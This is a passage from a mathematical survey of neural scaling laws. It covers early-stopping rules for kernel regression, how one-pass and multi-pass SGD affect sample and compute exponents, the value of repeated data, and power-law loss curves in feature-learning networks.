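The obvious rule is to stop when the bias has fallen to the level of the variance. Bias falls and variance rises during training, so the risk at that point is at most twice the lowest risk on the path. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (2020) uses this as its reference rule and notes that nobody can compute it, since it depends on the unknown target. Practical rules differ in what they substitute for the bias.

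Raskutti and colleagues use a worst case. If the target lies in the unit ball of the kernel's function space, meaning that its penalty $\sum_j f_j^2/\mu_j$ is at most 1, the squared bias is at most $1/(e\tau)$. They compute the variance from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and an estimate of the noise. Their rule, squared and rearranged, stops the run just before

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\min(1,\tau\hat\mu_i)>\frac{1}{4e^2\tau}.$$

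The stopping rule uses neither hold-out data nor the value of $a$. For a power-law kernel, it gives $\tau\propto(n/\sigma^2)^{b/(b+1)}$ and a risk of order $(\sigma^2/n)^{b/(b+1)}$, which is the best possible order over the whole class.

The rule's stopping time has the same exponent as $\tau^*$ when $a=b+1$, the value for a target on the edge of the function space. The running example has this value, so the rule gives the right exponent for its risk. However, the rule's constants make it stop too early. With a million examples it would stop at about $\tau=270$ instead of 2,470, and the risk would be almost four times the minimum. For the smooth target with $a=6$, the rule stops too late, and the risk exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.83. A target with $a<b+1$ lies outside the space that the theorem covers. The bias law then implies a risk exponent of $(a-1)/(b+1)$, which for the CIFAR-5M estimates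 is 0.05, compared with a best value of 0.13.

Raskutti and colleagues tested the rule on a tent-shaped target with the kernel $\min(x,x')$, for which $b=2$, at noise variance 1. In one example with 100 evenly spaced inputs and a step size of 0.25, the error reached its minimum by around 20 iterations and then rose. Over sample sizes from 10 to 300, with 10,000 trials at each, the error scaled as $n^{-2/3}$, as predicted. The tent's power falls as $j^{-4}$, so an optimally stopped run could in principle reach an exponent of 3/4. Above 50 examples, the rule did better than choosing when to stop by holding out half the data. It also did better than stopping when Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which predicts the error from the training data and the noise variance, began to rise. They caution that these two alternatives may be more robust when the target is outside the assumed space.

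Other rules are designed to adapt to the target. A rule built for one fixed smoothness cannot adjust to the target's actual smoothness, so *Adaptive Stopping Rule for Kernel-based Gradient Descent Algorithms* (2020) replaces the bias bound with the size of the change between successive iterates, which can be measured and behaves like the bias. *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models* (2024) estimates the population risk at every iteration from the training data alone, so that the experimenter can stop when the estimate starts to rise.

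*A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (Hoang, Berret and colleagues, 2026) estimates the stopping time without running gradient descent. The method bounds the population loss by the training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights, and solves for the time at which the bound stops falling. That time is roughly the logarithm of a signal-to-noise ratio divided by the largest eigenvalue. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, but it suits models with no more parameters than examples. In overparameterised models the test loss can fall again, to a lower minimum, and Hoang and colleagues point out that stopping at the first minimum is then a mistake.

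An experimenter can choose when to stop without knowing $a$, $b$ or $\sigma^2$ by setting some examples aside, tracking the error on them during training and keeping the predictor with the lowest error. Training on fewer examples multiplies the risk by a constant factor. In the running example this factor is 1.5 if half the data is set aside and 1.07 if a tenth is.

The held-out set must also be large enough to distinguish between stopping times. If two predictors differ by about the excess risk $R$ in mean square, label noise makes the measured gap between their losses fluctuate by about $2\sigma\sqrt{R/n_{\rm h}}$ on $n_{\rm h}$ held-out examples. This is smaller than $R$ only when $n_{\rm h}$ exceeds $4\sigma^2/R$, which is about 12,000 at the minimum in the running example, so 100,000 held-out examples are more than enough. Since $nR$ grows as $n^{1/a}$ at the best stopping time, the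 fraction of the data that must be held out shrinks as the dataset grows.

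## One pass or many: stochastic gradient descent and reused data

Full-batch gradient descent can train for any length of time on a dataset of any size, but one-pass SGD uses each example only once, so the sample size limits its training time. With batches of $B$ examples, it makes $T=n/B$ updates and trains for time $\tau=\eta n/B$. Once the step size $\eta$ reaches its stability limit, only more data, smaller batches or another pass can increase the training time. A task whose best stopping time grows faster than $n$ therefore needs several passes.

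### The noise that small batches add

The gradient on a small batch equals the full gradient on average, but it fluctuates from batch to batch. Suppose the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the step size is constant. In the $j$-th eigen-direction, each update shrinks the weight's error by a factor $1-\eta\mu_j$ and adds a random kick of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2\mu_j/B$. The kicks accumulate until the shrinkage balances them, which happens when the weight's variance is about $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$. A weight error in direction $j$ adds to the risk in proportion to $\mu_j$, so the total is

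$$R_{\rm noise}\approx\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2B}\sum_j\mu_j .$$

For $b=1.5$ the sum is 2.61. With $\sigma^2=1$, a step size of 0.1 and batches of one example, the noise keeps the excess risk above about 0.13 no matter how many examples the run uses.

A smaller step lowers this floor but also shortens the training time $\eta n$. Balancing the floor against the bias $(\eta n)^{-(a-1)/b}$ gives the best constant step and a sample exponent of $(a-1)/(a-1+b)$. For $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$, the exponent is 1/2, the value Bordelon and Mori found.

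Lowering the step size during the run works better. If SGD halves the step at regular intervals, about $\log n$ times in all, each stage lasts $n_{\rm eff}=n/\log n$ updates. The weight along direction $j$ keeps adjusting to each new step size until the step falls to about $1/(\mu_jn_{\rm eff})$, after which it barely changes. At that step size, noise in this direction adds about $\sigma^2/(2n_{\rm eff})$ to the risk, whatever $\mu_j$ is. The variance therefore scales as the number of learned directions divided by $n_{\rm eff}$, which matches full-batch gradient descent up to the logarithm. Averaging the weights over a run with a constant step has a similar effect and avoids the logarithm.

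*Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) finds that for a fixed number of updates, the batch size changes the noise terms but not the bias. For a fixed number of examples, larger batches mean fewer updates. Doubling both $B$ and $\eta$ keeps $\tau$ and the noise floor the same, so larger batches don't raise the risk until the step size reaches its stability limit. In the running example with a million examples, the best training time is about 4,000, so one pass can use about 4,000 updates on batches of 250. When $a\le b$, the best step size for single examples is already near the limit, so batches of more than a few examples shorten the training time and raise the risk.

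### The exponents for one pass

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved a joint law in width and sample size. Their inputs are Gaussian with a power-law spectrum, the target is linear, and the model sees $m$ random mixtures of the features. One-pass SGD trains it on single examples with the halving schedule. For noisy labels and $1<a<b+1$, the excess risk is, up to constant factors,

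$$R\approx m^{-(a-1)}+(\eta n_{\rm eff})^{-(a-1)/b}+\frac{\min\{m,(\eta n_{\rm eff})^{1/b}\}}{n_{\rm eff}} .$$

The upper and lower bounds match for every finite $m$ and $n$, whereas the mean-field theory of Bordelon and colleagues gives power laws only when one resource is limited and the others are unlimited.

Lin and colleagues wanted to explain why fitted scaling laws contain no term that grows with model size. Classical bounds have one because a larger model has more parameters to fit noise. In this law, the minimum in the variance term removes that growth because a single pass learns only about $(\eta n)^{1/b}$ directions, and extra width beyond that adds no variance.

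For a wide model, the variance divided by the bias is about $\eta^{a/b}n_{\rm eff}^{a/b-1}$. When $a<b$, this ratio goes to zero as the dataset grows. When $a=b$, it is about $\eta$ for every sample size, so in a very wide model the variance has the same power of $n$ as the bias and is smaller only by a constant factor. Lin and colleagues describe the variance in this case as strictly higher order, but the exponent is the same either way. When $a>b$, the variance dominates unless the initial step shrinks as $n_{\rm eff}^{b/a-1}$, which gives an exponent of $(a-1)/a$.

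| One-pass SGD | Sample exponent | $a=1.5$, $b=2$ | $a=2.5$, $b=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, best constant step, final weights | $(a-1)/(a-1+b)$ | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Noisy labels, decaying step or averaging, $a\le b$ | $(a-1)/b$ | 0.25 | – |
| Noisy labels, decaying step or averaging, $a>b$ | $(a-1)/a$ | – | 0.60 |
| Clean labels, constant step, $a<2b$ | $(a-1)/b$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The running example has $a=b+1$, just outside the theorem's range, where the upper bound on the bias gains a logarithmic factor. An earlier bound by Dieuleveut and Bach covers this case for averaged weights.

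Lin and colleagues tested the law in simulations with $a=b$, noise variance 1 and an initial step size of 0.1, averaging over 1,000 random targets and mixing matrices. They fitted the risk as the sum of a constant, a power of $m$ and a power of $n$.

| Spectrum exponent | Exponent | Predicted | Fitted, averaged weights | Fitted, final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | width | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
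| 1.5 | samples | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2 | width | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 2 | samples | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The sample exponents agree closely, but the width exponents are all somewhat too high. The simulations truncate the spectrum at 20,000 features for $b=1.5$ and at 2,000 for $b=2$. The missing tail makes the error fall faster as the width approaches the number of features, which may partly explain the high width exponents.

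One pass uses compute $C=mn$. For $a\le b$, the best split between $m$ and $n$ gives the compute exponent $(a-1)/(1+b)$ derived earlier for abundant data. For $a>b$, label noise forces smaller steps and the exponent drops to $(a-1)/(1+a)$, which in the running example is a change from 0.6 to 0.43.

### When SGD noise limits the risk on clean labels

Clean labels do not remove the noise in SGD. While the model still makes errors, different examples give different gradients, so each update carries noise in proportion to the current risk. Noise from an early update decays in direction $j$ as $e^{-2\mu_j\tau}$, and its contribution to the risk at time $\tau$ is proportional to

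$$\sum_j\mu_j^2e^{-2\mu_j\tau}\propto\tau^{-(2-1/b)}\qquad(b>1).$$

For hard tasks the bias $\tau^{-(a-1)/b}$ falls more slowly than the SGD noise, so the noise only multiplies the risk by a constant. When $a>2b$, the noise falls more slowly than the bias. With $a=6$ and $b=1.5$, the risk falls as $\tau^{-3.3}$ under gradient flow on unlimited data, but only as $\tau^{-1.33}$ under one-pass SGD with a constant step.

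Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied how this noise affects the best division of compute between width and training time. They ran one-pass SGD with unlimited data on a model parameterised by data complexity, target complexity and width. The plane of data and target complexity divides into four phases, with three further subphases. The boundaries depend on whether model capacity, optimiser noise or the embedding of the features in the model matters most, and each phase has its own compute-optimal width and exponents.

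By the calculation above, for $b>1$, SGD noise sets the trade-off when $a>2b$. The compute-optimal width in that region balances the errors of a finite model against the SGD noise rather than against the bias. The image task that Bordelon and colleagues measured is far from this region.

### When one pass is not enough

With noisy labels the best stopping time $\tau^*$ grows as $n^{b/a}$, as derived earlier. One pass over single examples can supply any training time up to a constant times $n$. If $b\le a$, a single pass with a suitably small step therefore reaches $\tau^*$. If $b>a$, even the largest stable step falls short, and the number of passes needed grows as

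$$\frac{\tau^*}{n}\propto n^{b/a-1}.$$

For $a=1.5$, $b=2$ and a million examples, $\tau^*$ is of order $10^8$, or about 100 passes. The risk falls as $n^{-1/4}$ with one pass and as $n^{-1/3}$ with about $n^{1/3}$ passes. Ignoring constants, these risks are 0.032 and 0.010 at $n=10^6$.

The constants from the earlier bias and variance formulas make the gain smaller. The table uses noise variance 1 and a step size of 0.5, so each pass adds 500,000 to the training time. It leaves out the noise from sampling single examples, which a decaying step keeps small.

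| Passes | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0573 | 0.0007 | 0.0581 |
| 10 | 0.0322 | 0.0023 | 0.0346 |
| 100 | 0.0181 | 0.0073 | 0.0255 |
| 1,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0232 | 0.0334 |

A hundred passes cut the risk by a factor of 2.3, and most of that reduction comes in the first ten. Going from 10 passes to 100 takes ten times the compute and lowers the risk by 26 percent.

The sample exponent improves only if the number of passes grows with the dataset. Making four passes at every sample size multiplies the risk by about 0.7 in this example, but the exponent stays at 1/4. An experimenter who always trains for the same number of epochs would therefore measure the one-pass exponent, even though the best achievable exponent is higher.

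Batch size also affects how many times the data must be reused. Full-batch gradient descent advances the training time by only $\eta$ per pass, so it would need on the order of $10^8$ passes to reach the same $\tau^*$.

### Easy and hard problems

Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018) proved in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* that multiple passes improve the exponent. They call a problem easy if one pass can reach the best rate and hard otherwise. In the notation used here, the boundary is $a=b$.

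Their algorithm draws single examples at random with replacement, keeps the step size constant and averages the weights. The proof assumes that the features and labels are bounded, and that the spectrum and the target's coefficients both decay at least as fast as a power law. It also limits how large a function can be at any single input relative to its typical size, through a parameter $\mu$ between 0 and 1. For smooth (Sobolev) kernels, $\mu$ can be as small as about $1/b$.

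If $\mu b<a<b$, about $n^{b/a}$ updates give a risk of order $n^{-(a-1)/a}$, compared with $n^{-(a-1)/b}$ for one pass. If $\mu b\ge a$, the bound still improves on one pass, but by less. The proof compares SGD with full-batch gradient descent on the same data, because the usual one-pass argument fails when an example is reused and the weights already depend on it. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mean-field theory of random features, with separate terms for ordinary dependence on past updates and for repeated data.

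Whether a problem is hard depends on the kernel as well as the target. A step function on an interval has Fourier coefficients that fall as $1/j$, so $a=2$. Learning it with a kernel whose eigenvalues fall as $j^{-2}$ is on the boundary between easy and hard. Learning it with a smoother kernel, whose eigenvalues fall as $j^{-3}$, is hard and needs about $n^{1/2}$ passes.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested almost exactly this case with spline kernels on 100 to 1,000 examples. Their four targets all have $a=2$, and the kernels have $b=1.5$, 2, 2.5 and 3. For each sample size they found the number of updates that minimised the test error, averaged over 100 runs. This number grew in proportion to $n$ in the two cases with $b\le2$, since stopping sooner would leave examples unused. For $b=2.5$ and $b=3$ the growth was very close to the predicted $n^{1.25}$ and $n^{1.5}$. Cycling through the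 data in order, or reshuffling it for every pass, gave the same scaling.

They also fitted a linear model to MNIST, where their estimates correspond to $b=1.7$ and $a\approx1.61$. The best number of passes grew with the sample size, as predicted for a hard problem. But these estimates are so close to the boundary that the formula predicts only 13 percent more passes for ten times the data. The result supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about the exponent.

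*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) added model width. It kept the assumptions of the one-pass theorem (Gaussian inputs, a linear target, power laws, noisy labels and random mixing) and drew single examples with replacement. The risk has four parts: the label noise, the error due to finite width, the excess risk of full-batch gradient descent, and a fluctuation term from the random order of examples.

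For a fixed dataset, the SGD weights equal the full-batch weights on average, so the fluctuation can only raise the risk. It is at most of order

$$\eta\log n\left[\tau^{1/b-1}+\frac{\tau^{1/b}}{n}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the step size times the effective number of updates, which is smaller than $T$ by a logarithm. This goes to zero with the step size, and for $a\le b$ the bias and variance of full-batch descent outweigh it up to $\tau\approx n^{b/a}$. The excess risk is then of order $m^{-(a-1)}+\tau^{-(a-1)/b}$. Up to constant factors, $k$ passes over $n$ examples are as good as one pass over $kn$ fresh examples, provided $k$ is below about $n^{b/a-1}$.

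Reuse therefore saves data without extra compute. With compute $C=mT$, the best compute exponent is the same for one pass and many, but one pass needs about $C^{b/(b+1)}$ distinct examples while multi-pass SGD needs about $C^{a/(b+1)}$. For $a=1.5$, $b=2$ and $C=10^{12}$, the best width is about 10,000 and the best number of updates is about $10^8$. One pass then needs $10^8$ examples, while 100 passes need $10^6$. Reuse saves data only when the model is wide enough that data is the scarcer resource, which here means $m$ well above $n^{1/a}$.

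The simulations used the same exponents, $a=1.5$ and $b=2$, with noise variance 1, 10,000 features and a model of width 1,000. The fitted sample exponents were close to the predicted 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for many. Below the threshold, several passes over the same data matched one pass over fresh data. The two exponents are hard to tell apart, because the risks they predict diverge by a factor of only 1.2 for every tenfold increase in data.

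When $a>2$, the rate $n^{-(a-1)/a}$ is the best possible, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $n$. For smaller $a$, including in the worked example, nobody knows the best rate, so another algorithm might improve on the example's rate of $n^{-1/3}$.

### What a repeated example is worth

Matching up to constant factors still allows a repeated example to be worth much less than a fresh one. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, using an effective reuse rate $E(K,n)$. If one epoch needs $n'$ fresh examples to reach the same risk as $K$ epochs on $n$ examples, with the best constant step size in both cases, then $E(K,n)=n'/n$. If repeated data were as good as fresh data, $E$ would equal $K$.

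In the worked example with the step fixed at 0.5, this comparison gives $E\approx7.8$ for 10 passes and $E\approx26$ for 100. Well below the threshold, a repeated example is worth nearly as much as a fresh one, but by the threshold it is worth only about a quarter as much.

Yan and colleagues proved results for two kinds of linear regression. In one, the number of features is fixed, every eigenvalue is bounded away from zero and the labels are noisy. The best excess risk is then proportional to $\log(Kn)/(Kn)$ when $K$ is much smaller than $\log n$, and to $1/n$ when $K$ is much larger. The reuse rate is close to $K$ in the first regime and levels off at a multiple of $\log n$ in the second.

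The logarithm comes from the constant step size. The slowest direction needs a training time of order $\log(Kn)$ to converge, so $\eta$ must be at least of order $\log(Kn)/(Kn)$. With one pass, the noise floor, which is proportional to $\eta$, is therefore larger than the unavoidable statistical error of order $1/n$. More epochs allow a smaller step, which lowers the floor until the statistical error dominates at $K\approx\log n$. With a decaying step, one pass comes within a constant factor of the statistical error. The gain from reuse is then at most of the order of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and no longer grows with $n$.

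Their other setting has clean labels and features that appear one at a time, as words do in text. Feature $i$ appears with probability proportional to $i^{-f}$, and its squared size is $i^{-g}$. Its eigenvalue is the product, so $b=f+g$, and the target gives every feature the same typical weight, so $a=b$. For $K$ epochs on $n$ examples, they find

$$R\propto\begin{cases}(Kn)^{-(b-1)/b}& K\ll n^{g/f}\\ n^{-(b-1)/f}& K\gg n^{g/f}.\end{cases}$$

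Because $a=b$ here, the formula for noisy labels, $n^{b/a-1}$, would give a constant number of useful passes. The actual threshold differs because label noise does not stop the improvement, so training remains useful until the model has learned everything the examples contain. A feature that never appears in the dataset cannot be learned, and $n$ examples usually include only about the first $n^{1/f}$ features. SGD learns about $(Kn)^{1/b}$ features in $K$ epochs, which reaches $n^{1/f}$ when $K=n^{g/f}$.

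The same argument applies to Gaussian inputs with clean labels, where $n$ examples determine about $n$ directions. SGD with small steps takes a training time of order $n^b$ to learn them, so extra passes help until there have been about $n^{b-1}$.

| Setting | What ends the benefit | Useful passes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, power laws, $a\ge b$ | label noise | one, with a suitable step |
| Noisy labels, power laws, $a<b$ | label noise | $n^{b/a-1}$ |
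| Noisy labels, fixed dimension, constant step | statistical error | $\log n$ |
| Clean labels, Gaussian power-law inputs | directions the sample cannot determine | $n^{b-1}$ |
| Clean labels, one feature per example | features missing from the sample | $n^{g/f}$ |

For $a=1.5$ and $b=2$, with a million examples, the risk keeps falling for about 100 passes if the labels are noisy, but could keep falling for up to a million passes if they are clean. Even a little label noise makes a large difference to the risk in a long training run.

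In simulations with $f=3.5$, $g=1$ and 100,000 features, the reuse rate at large $K$ grew as $n^{0.279}$, close to the predicted $n^{2/7}\approx n^{0.286}$. Yan and colleagues simulated the fixed-dimensional case with 100 features and 3 to 20 epochs. The reuse rate rose roughly linearly with $\log n$ on small datasets and levelled off near $K$ on large ones.

They also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared these runs with one pass over 200 billion fresh tokens. For about the first five epochs, the reuse rate stayed close to the number of epochs. They defined the saturation point as the epoch at which $E/K$ falls to 0.75, and fitted it as $0.80\log n+5.21$, with $n$ in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, the fit gives about 4 epochs for the smallest dataset and 6 for the largest.

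A second set of runs, in which the learning rate fell during a final epoch, gave a steeper fit, $2.35\log n+5.25$. The growth with dataset size therefore does not require a constant step size, although it does in fixed-dimensional regression. The form of the growth is much less certain, because the datasets span only a factor of ten. Over that range, a power law with an exponent of about 0.17 would give almost the same saturation points as the first logarithmic fit. The language models also learn features during training, which none of these linear theories account for.

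## Training time in networks that learn features

A network that learns features, unlike a linear model, has to find the relevant directions before it can fit the target along them. Its weights start in random directions that carry almost no information about the target, so the gradient towards any one feature is tiny and the risk barely changes. Once a neuron has turned far enough towards a feature, the gradient grows and the risk drops. The loss curve is a staircase when the target has a few features, but the steps can merge into a power law when it has many features of different strengths.

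### How steps add up to a power law

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, proved this for a network with squared activations. The inputs are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with no preferred direction. The target is a sum of squared projections onto $r$ orthogonal directions, with strengths $s_j\propto j^{-\gamma}$, and the labels are noiseless. The network has $m$ neurons and trains by gradient flow on unlimited data.

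Let $g_j$ be the fraction of feature $j$'s direction that lies in the span of the network's weights. If the features did not interact, it would follow a logistic equation,

$$\frac{dg_j}{d\tau}=\kappa\,s_j\,g_j(1-g_j),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{\sqrt m\,\big(\sum_i s_i^2\big)^{1/2}},$$

starting from about $m/d$. While $g_j$ is small it grows exponentially at rate $\kappa s_j$, so it reaches one half at

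$$\tau_j\approx\frac{\log(d/m)}{\kappa\,s_j}.$$

The waiting time is inversely proportional to the feature's strength. In a real run the features interact, because they all compete for the same neurons. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore bound the matrix of alignments from above and below. The matrix obeys a Riccati equation, under which a larger starting matrix stays larger, so they choose two diagonal starting matrices, one larger and one smaller than the true one. The features evolve independently from a diagonal start, and both bounds converge to the same limit as $d$ grows.

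In that limit each feature removes its share of the risk, $s_j^2/\sum_i s_i^2$, at time $\tau_j$. By time $\tau$ the network has learned the features up to about $j=\tau^{1/\gamma}$, and the power of the rest gives the time law, as it did in the linear model. A network with $m$ neurons can learn at most $m$ features, which adds a floor. For $\gamma>1/2$,

$$R\approx\tau^{-(2\gamma-1)/\gamma}+m^{-(2\gamma-1)}.$$

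With $\gamma=1$ and unlimited width, the remaining risk is 39 percent of its initial value at time 1, 5.8 percent at time 10 and 0.60 percent at time 100, where one unit of time is the time needed to learn the strongest feature. On logarithmic axes, the risk falls with an average slope of 0.83 between times 1 and 10 and 0.98 between times 10 and 100, approaching the predicted 1.

The time exponent has the same form as the kernel exponent $(a-1)/b$, with $a=2\gamma$ and $b=\gamma$. In a kernel model, the target's power and the speed of learning are separate, but here the strength $s_j$ determines both. The time exponent therefore cannot exceed 2, however fast the strengths decay.

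There is no such law for $\gamma<1/2$, where the sum of $s_j^2$ grows with the number of features and most of the risk therefore lies in the many weak ones. As a fraction of its initial value, the risk falls as $1-Ct^{(1-2\gamma)/\gamma}$, with $t$ measured in units proportional to $r\log d$. With $\gamma=1/4$ and enough neurons, the risk is still 99 percent of its initial value after a tenth of the time needed to learn all the features, and 75 percent after half of it.

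The steps need not be sharp. A logistic curve takes $4.4/(\kappa s_j)$ to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and it reaches its halfway point after $\log(d/m)/(\kappa s_j)$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the time to the halfway point is $4.6/(\kappa s_j)$, so the rise takes almost as long. Gradual steps don't change the exponent, because it depends only on how the learning time varies with $j$.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to other architectures by showing that perceptrons, convolutional layers and attention layers all reduce to the same quadratic form when the weights are small. If the features do not interact, feature $j$ switches on after a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ divided by its growth rate, where $\epsilon$ is the scale of the initial weights. If growth rates fall as $j^{-b}$ and risk contributions fall as $j^{-a}$, the time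 exponent is again $(a-1)/b$.

The experiments also show how much the law depends on structure in the data. A network given Fourier features with power-law strengths produced a slope close to the predicted one, but slightly steeper because its initial weights were not infinitesimal. A standard network trained on the raw input showed no power law. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) and *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) also connect sequential learning to scaling laws. The second paper does so in a hierarchical model whose latent features have power-law weights.

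### Step size and sample cost in quadratic networks

Ben Arous and colleagues then replace gradient flow with one-pass SGD, using one example per step. Their algorithm keeps the neurons orthonormal after every update and sets their sizes at the end, using about $m^2$ further examples, up to logarithms. For $\gamma>1/2$, the step size must be of order $1/d$ divided by a power of $\log d$. SGD then tracks gradient flow and needs about $d$ examples, up to logarithms. Kernel methods need about $d^2$ examples to learn a quadratic target, so at $d=10{,}000$ they need roughly $10^8$, compared with $10^4$ for SGD.

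Since each update uses one new example, the risk falls with the same exponent in $n$ as in training time. This equality depends on the theorem fixing the number of features to learn before letting $d$ grow. Every relevant $s_j$ is then a constant, and the logarithms can absorb any dependence on it. For $\gamma<1/2$, the network has to learn a fixed share of all $r$ features. The step size then contains an extra factor $r^{-\gamma}$, the strength of the weakest feature, and training needs about $d\,r^{1+\gamma}$ examples. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that $dr$ examples would suffice for $0<\gamma<1/2$.

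The measured slopes test only the time law, because they come from gradient descent on the population loss. The simulations used $d=5{,}000$, 2,400 target features and networks of 32 to 512 neurons, with an activation that combined a linear and a quadratic part. After an initial drop caused by the linear part, the slope was $-1.08$ for $\gamma=1$, where theory gives $-1$, and $-1.38$ for $\gamma=1.5$, where theory gives $-4/3$. These slopes are medians over widths, fitted to a range that the experimenters chose by eye, so the method can't establish agreement much closer than 8 percent. Networks with ReLU activations, $\max(0,z)$, also had a phase with nearly the predicted slope, but their slope changed again late in training, probably because of the higher-order parts of the activation.

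### Harder activations and longer plateaus

The length of a plateau depends on the activation. Any reasonable function of a Gaussian variable $z$ is a sum of uncorrelated Hermite polynomials ($1$, $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on). The activation's information exponent $k$ is the lowest nonzero degree in this sum, which is 1 for ReLU and 2 for the quadratic activation. A neuron whose overlap with a target direction is $u$ receives a gradient towards it proportional to $s_j\,u^{k-1}$. A random start in $d$ dimensions has $u\approx d^{-1/2}$, so the initial gradient is much weaker when $k$ is larger.

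For the normalised fourth-degree polynomial, which has $k=4$, the squared overlap obeys

$$\frac{d(u^2)}{d\tau}\approx 8s_j\,u^4,\qquad u^2(\tau)\approx\frac{1}{1/u_0^2-8s_j\tau}.$$

The approximate solution diverges at $\tau=1/(8s_ju_0^2)$, which is of order $d/s_j$. At $d=1{,}000$, with $u_0^2=0.001$, the squared overlap is 0.002 halfway to that time, 0.01 at 90 percent of it and 0.1 at 99 percent. In general, the plateau lasts a time of order $d^{k/2-1}/s_j$, compared with $\log(d)/s_j$ for the quadratic activation.

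Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that these plateaus still add up to a power law for even activations with $k>2$. They train all the weights together by one-pass SGD from a very small initialisation. The features are learned nearly independently because small neurons hardly influence one another, and because a feature disappears from the remaining error once a neuron has matched it, so the gradient no longer moves other neurons toward it. Each feature's recovery time depends on its strength and on its largest initial overlap with any unused neuron, so the order of learning only roughly follows the order of strengths. Recovering the strongest $j$ features takes about $j\log j$ neurons.

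For $\gamma>1/2$ their loss law is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$R\approx m^{-(2\gamma-1)}+\Big(\frac{\eta T}{d^{\,k/2-1}}\Big)^{-(2\gamma-1)/\gamma}.$$

The exponents are the same as for the quadratic network, and the activation only rescales training time. With a constant step size and compute $C=mT$, balancing the two terms gives a risk of order $C^{-(2\gamma-1)/(1+\gamma)}$, which is $C^{-1/3}$ for $\gamma=0.8$. Gradient descent on the population loss with $d=2{,}048$ and 1,024 features gave a slightly steeper slope, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of features.

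### Why the sample exponent can be half the time exponent

The step size in that law cannot stay fixed when the aim is to learn ever weaker features. During the plateau for feature $j$, with $k=4$, the squared overlap is about $1/d$, and each single-example update adds a random kick to it with variance of about $\eta^2/d$. Over $T$ updates the kicks accumulate to a typical size of $\eta\sqrt{T/d}$. They must stay below $1/d$, or they swamp the signal. Learning feature $j$ takes $T_j\approx d/(\eta s_j)$ updates, and substituting this into the condition gives

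$$\eta\lesssim\frac{s_j}{d^2},\qquad T_j\approx\frac{d^3}{s_j^2}.$$

For general $k$, learning feature $j$ takes $d^{k-1}/s_j^2$ examples. One factor of $1/s_j$ comes from the longer plateau and the other from the smaller step. With $s_j\propto j^{-\gamma}$, $n$ examples suffice for about $n^{1/(2\gamma)}$ features, and the risk falls as $n^{-(2\gamma-1)/(2\gamma)}$. This exponent is half the one for training time, and the best-tuned minimiser on noisy labels has the same exponent in $n$.

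Both exponents can appear in the same experiment. Take $\gamma=1$ and count examples in units of $d^3$, with every constant equal to 1.

| Examples | Features learned, step tuned for 100 features | Features learned, step tuned to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

The remaining risk is roughly one over the number of features learned, so it falls as $1/n$ along the single run in the middle column and as $n^{-1/2}$ across the separately tuned runs in the last column. Estimating the sample exponent from one training curve would therefore overstate it by a factor of two.

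The theorem supports this reading only when the width $m$ and the number of target features $P$ are fixed. Its condition on the step size also contains the factor $1/(mP)$ and the square of the initial margin between the winning neurons and the rest, which is of order $1/(mP\max(m,P))$. For $m\le P$, the permitted step therefore shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-3}$. If the width grows with the number of features sought, the theorem's bound on training time grows at least as fast as $j^{2\gamma+3}$, and the exponent it guarantees is at most $(2\gamma-1)/(2\gamma+3)$. For $\gamma=1$ this is 1/5, compared with 1/2 at fixed width. These factors come from a sufficient condition and are probably far from necessary. The theorem also requires $d$ to exceed the margin to the power $-8$, which is at least $10^{24}$ even for $m=P=10$, so no simulation can test it directly.

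The halving may also be too pessimistic for clean labels, because the argument treats the gradient noise as constant. Its variance would instead fall in proportion to the risk, as in the linear model. The condition on the kicks then becomes $\eta^2\sum_t R(t)\lesssim 1/d$. For $\gamma>1$ the risk falls faster than $1/t$, the sum converges early, and one step size of order $1/d^2$ works for every feature, so the sample exponent would stay at $(2\gamma-1)/\gamma$. For $1/2<\gamma<1$ the same calculation gives $2\gamma-1$, the exponent that Defilippis and colleagues found for the minimiser with clean labels. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that the noise variance is proportional to the current risk, that kicks at different updates are independent, and that learned features stay learned. Label noise would stop the variance from falling and restore the halved exponent.

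### When feature learning beats the kernel exponent

The networks so far start with no ranking of the directions, so there is no useful kernel law to compare them with. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* supplies the comparison with a two-layer linear network built on the eigenfunctions of its initial kernel. Training the second layer alone gives the kernel law, with time exponent $p=(a-1)/b$. Training both layers lets the network reweight its initial features. The time exponent is then

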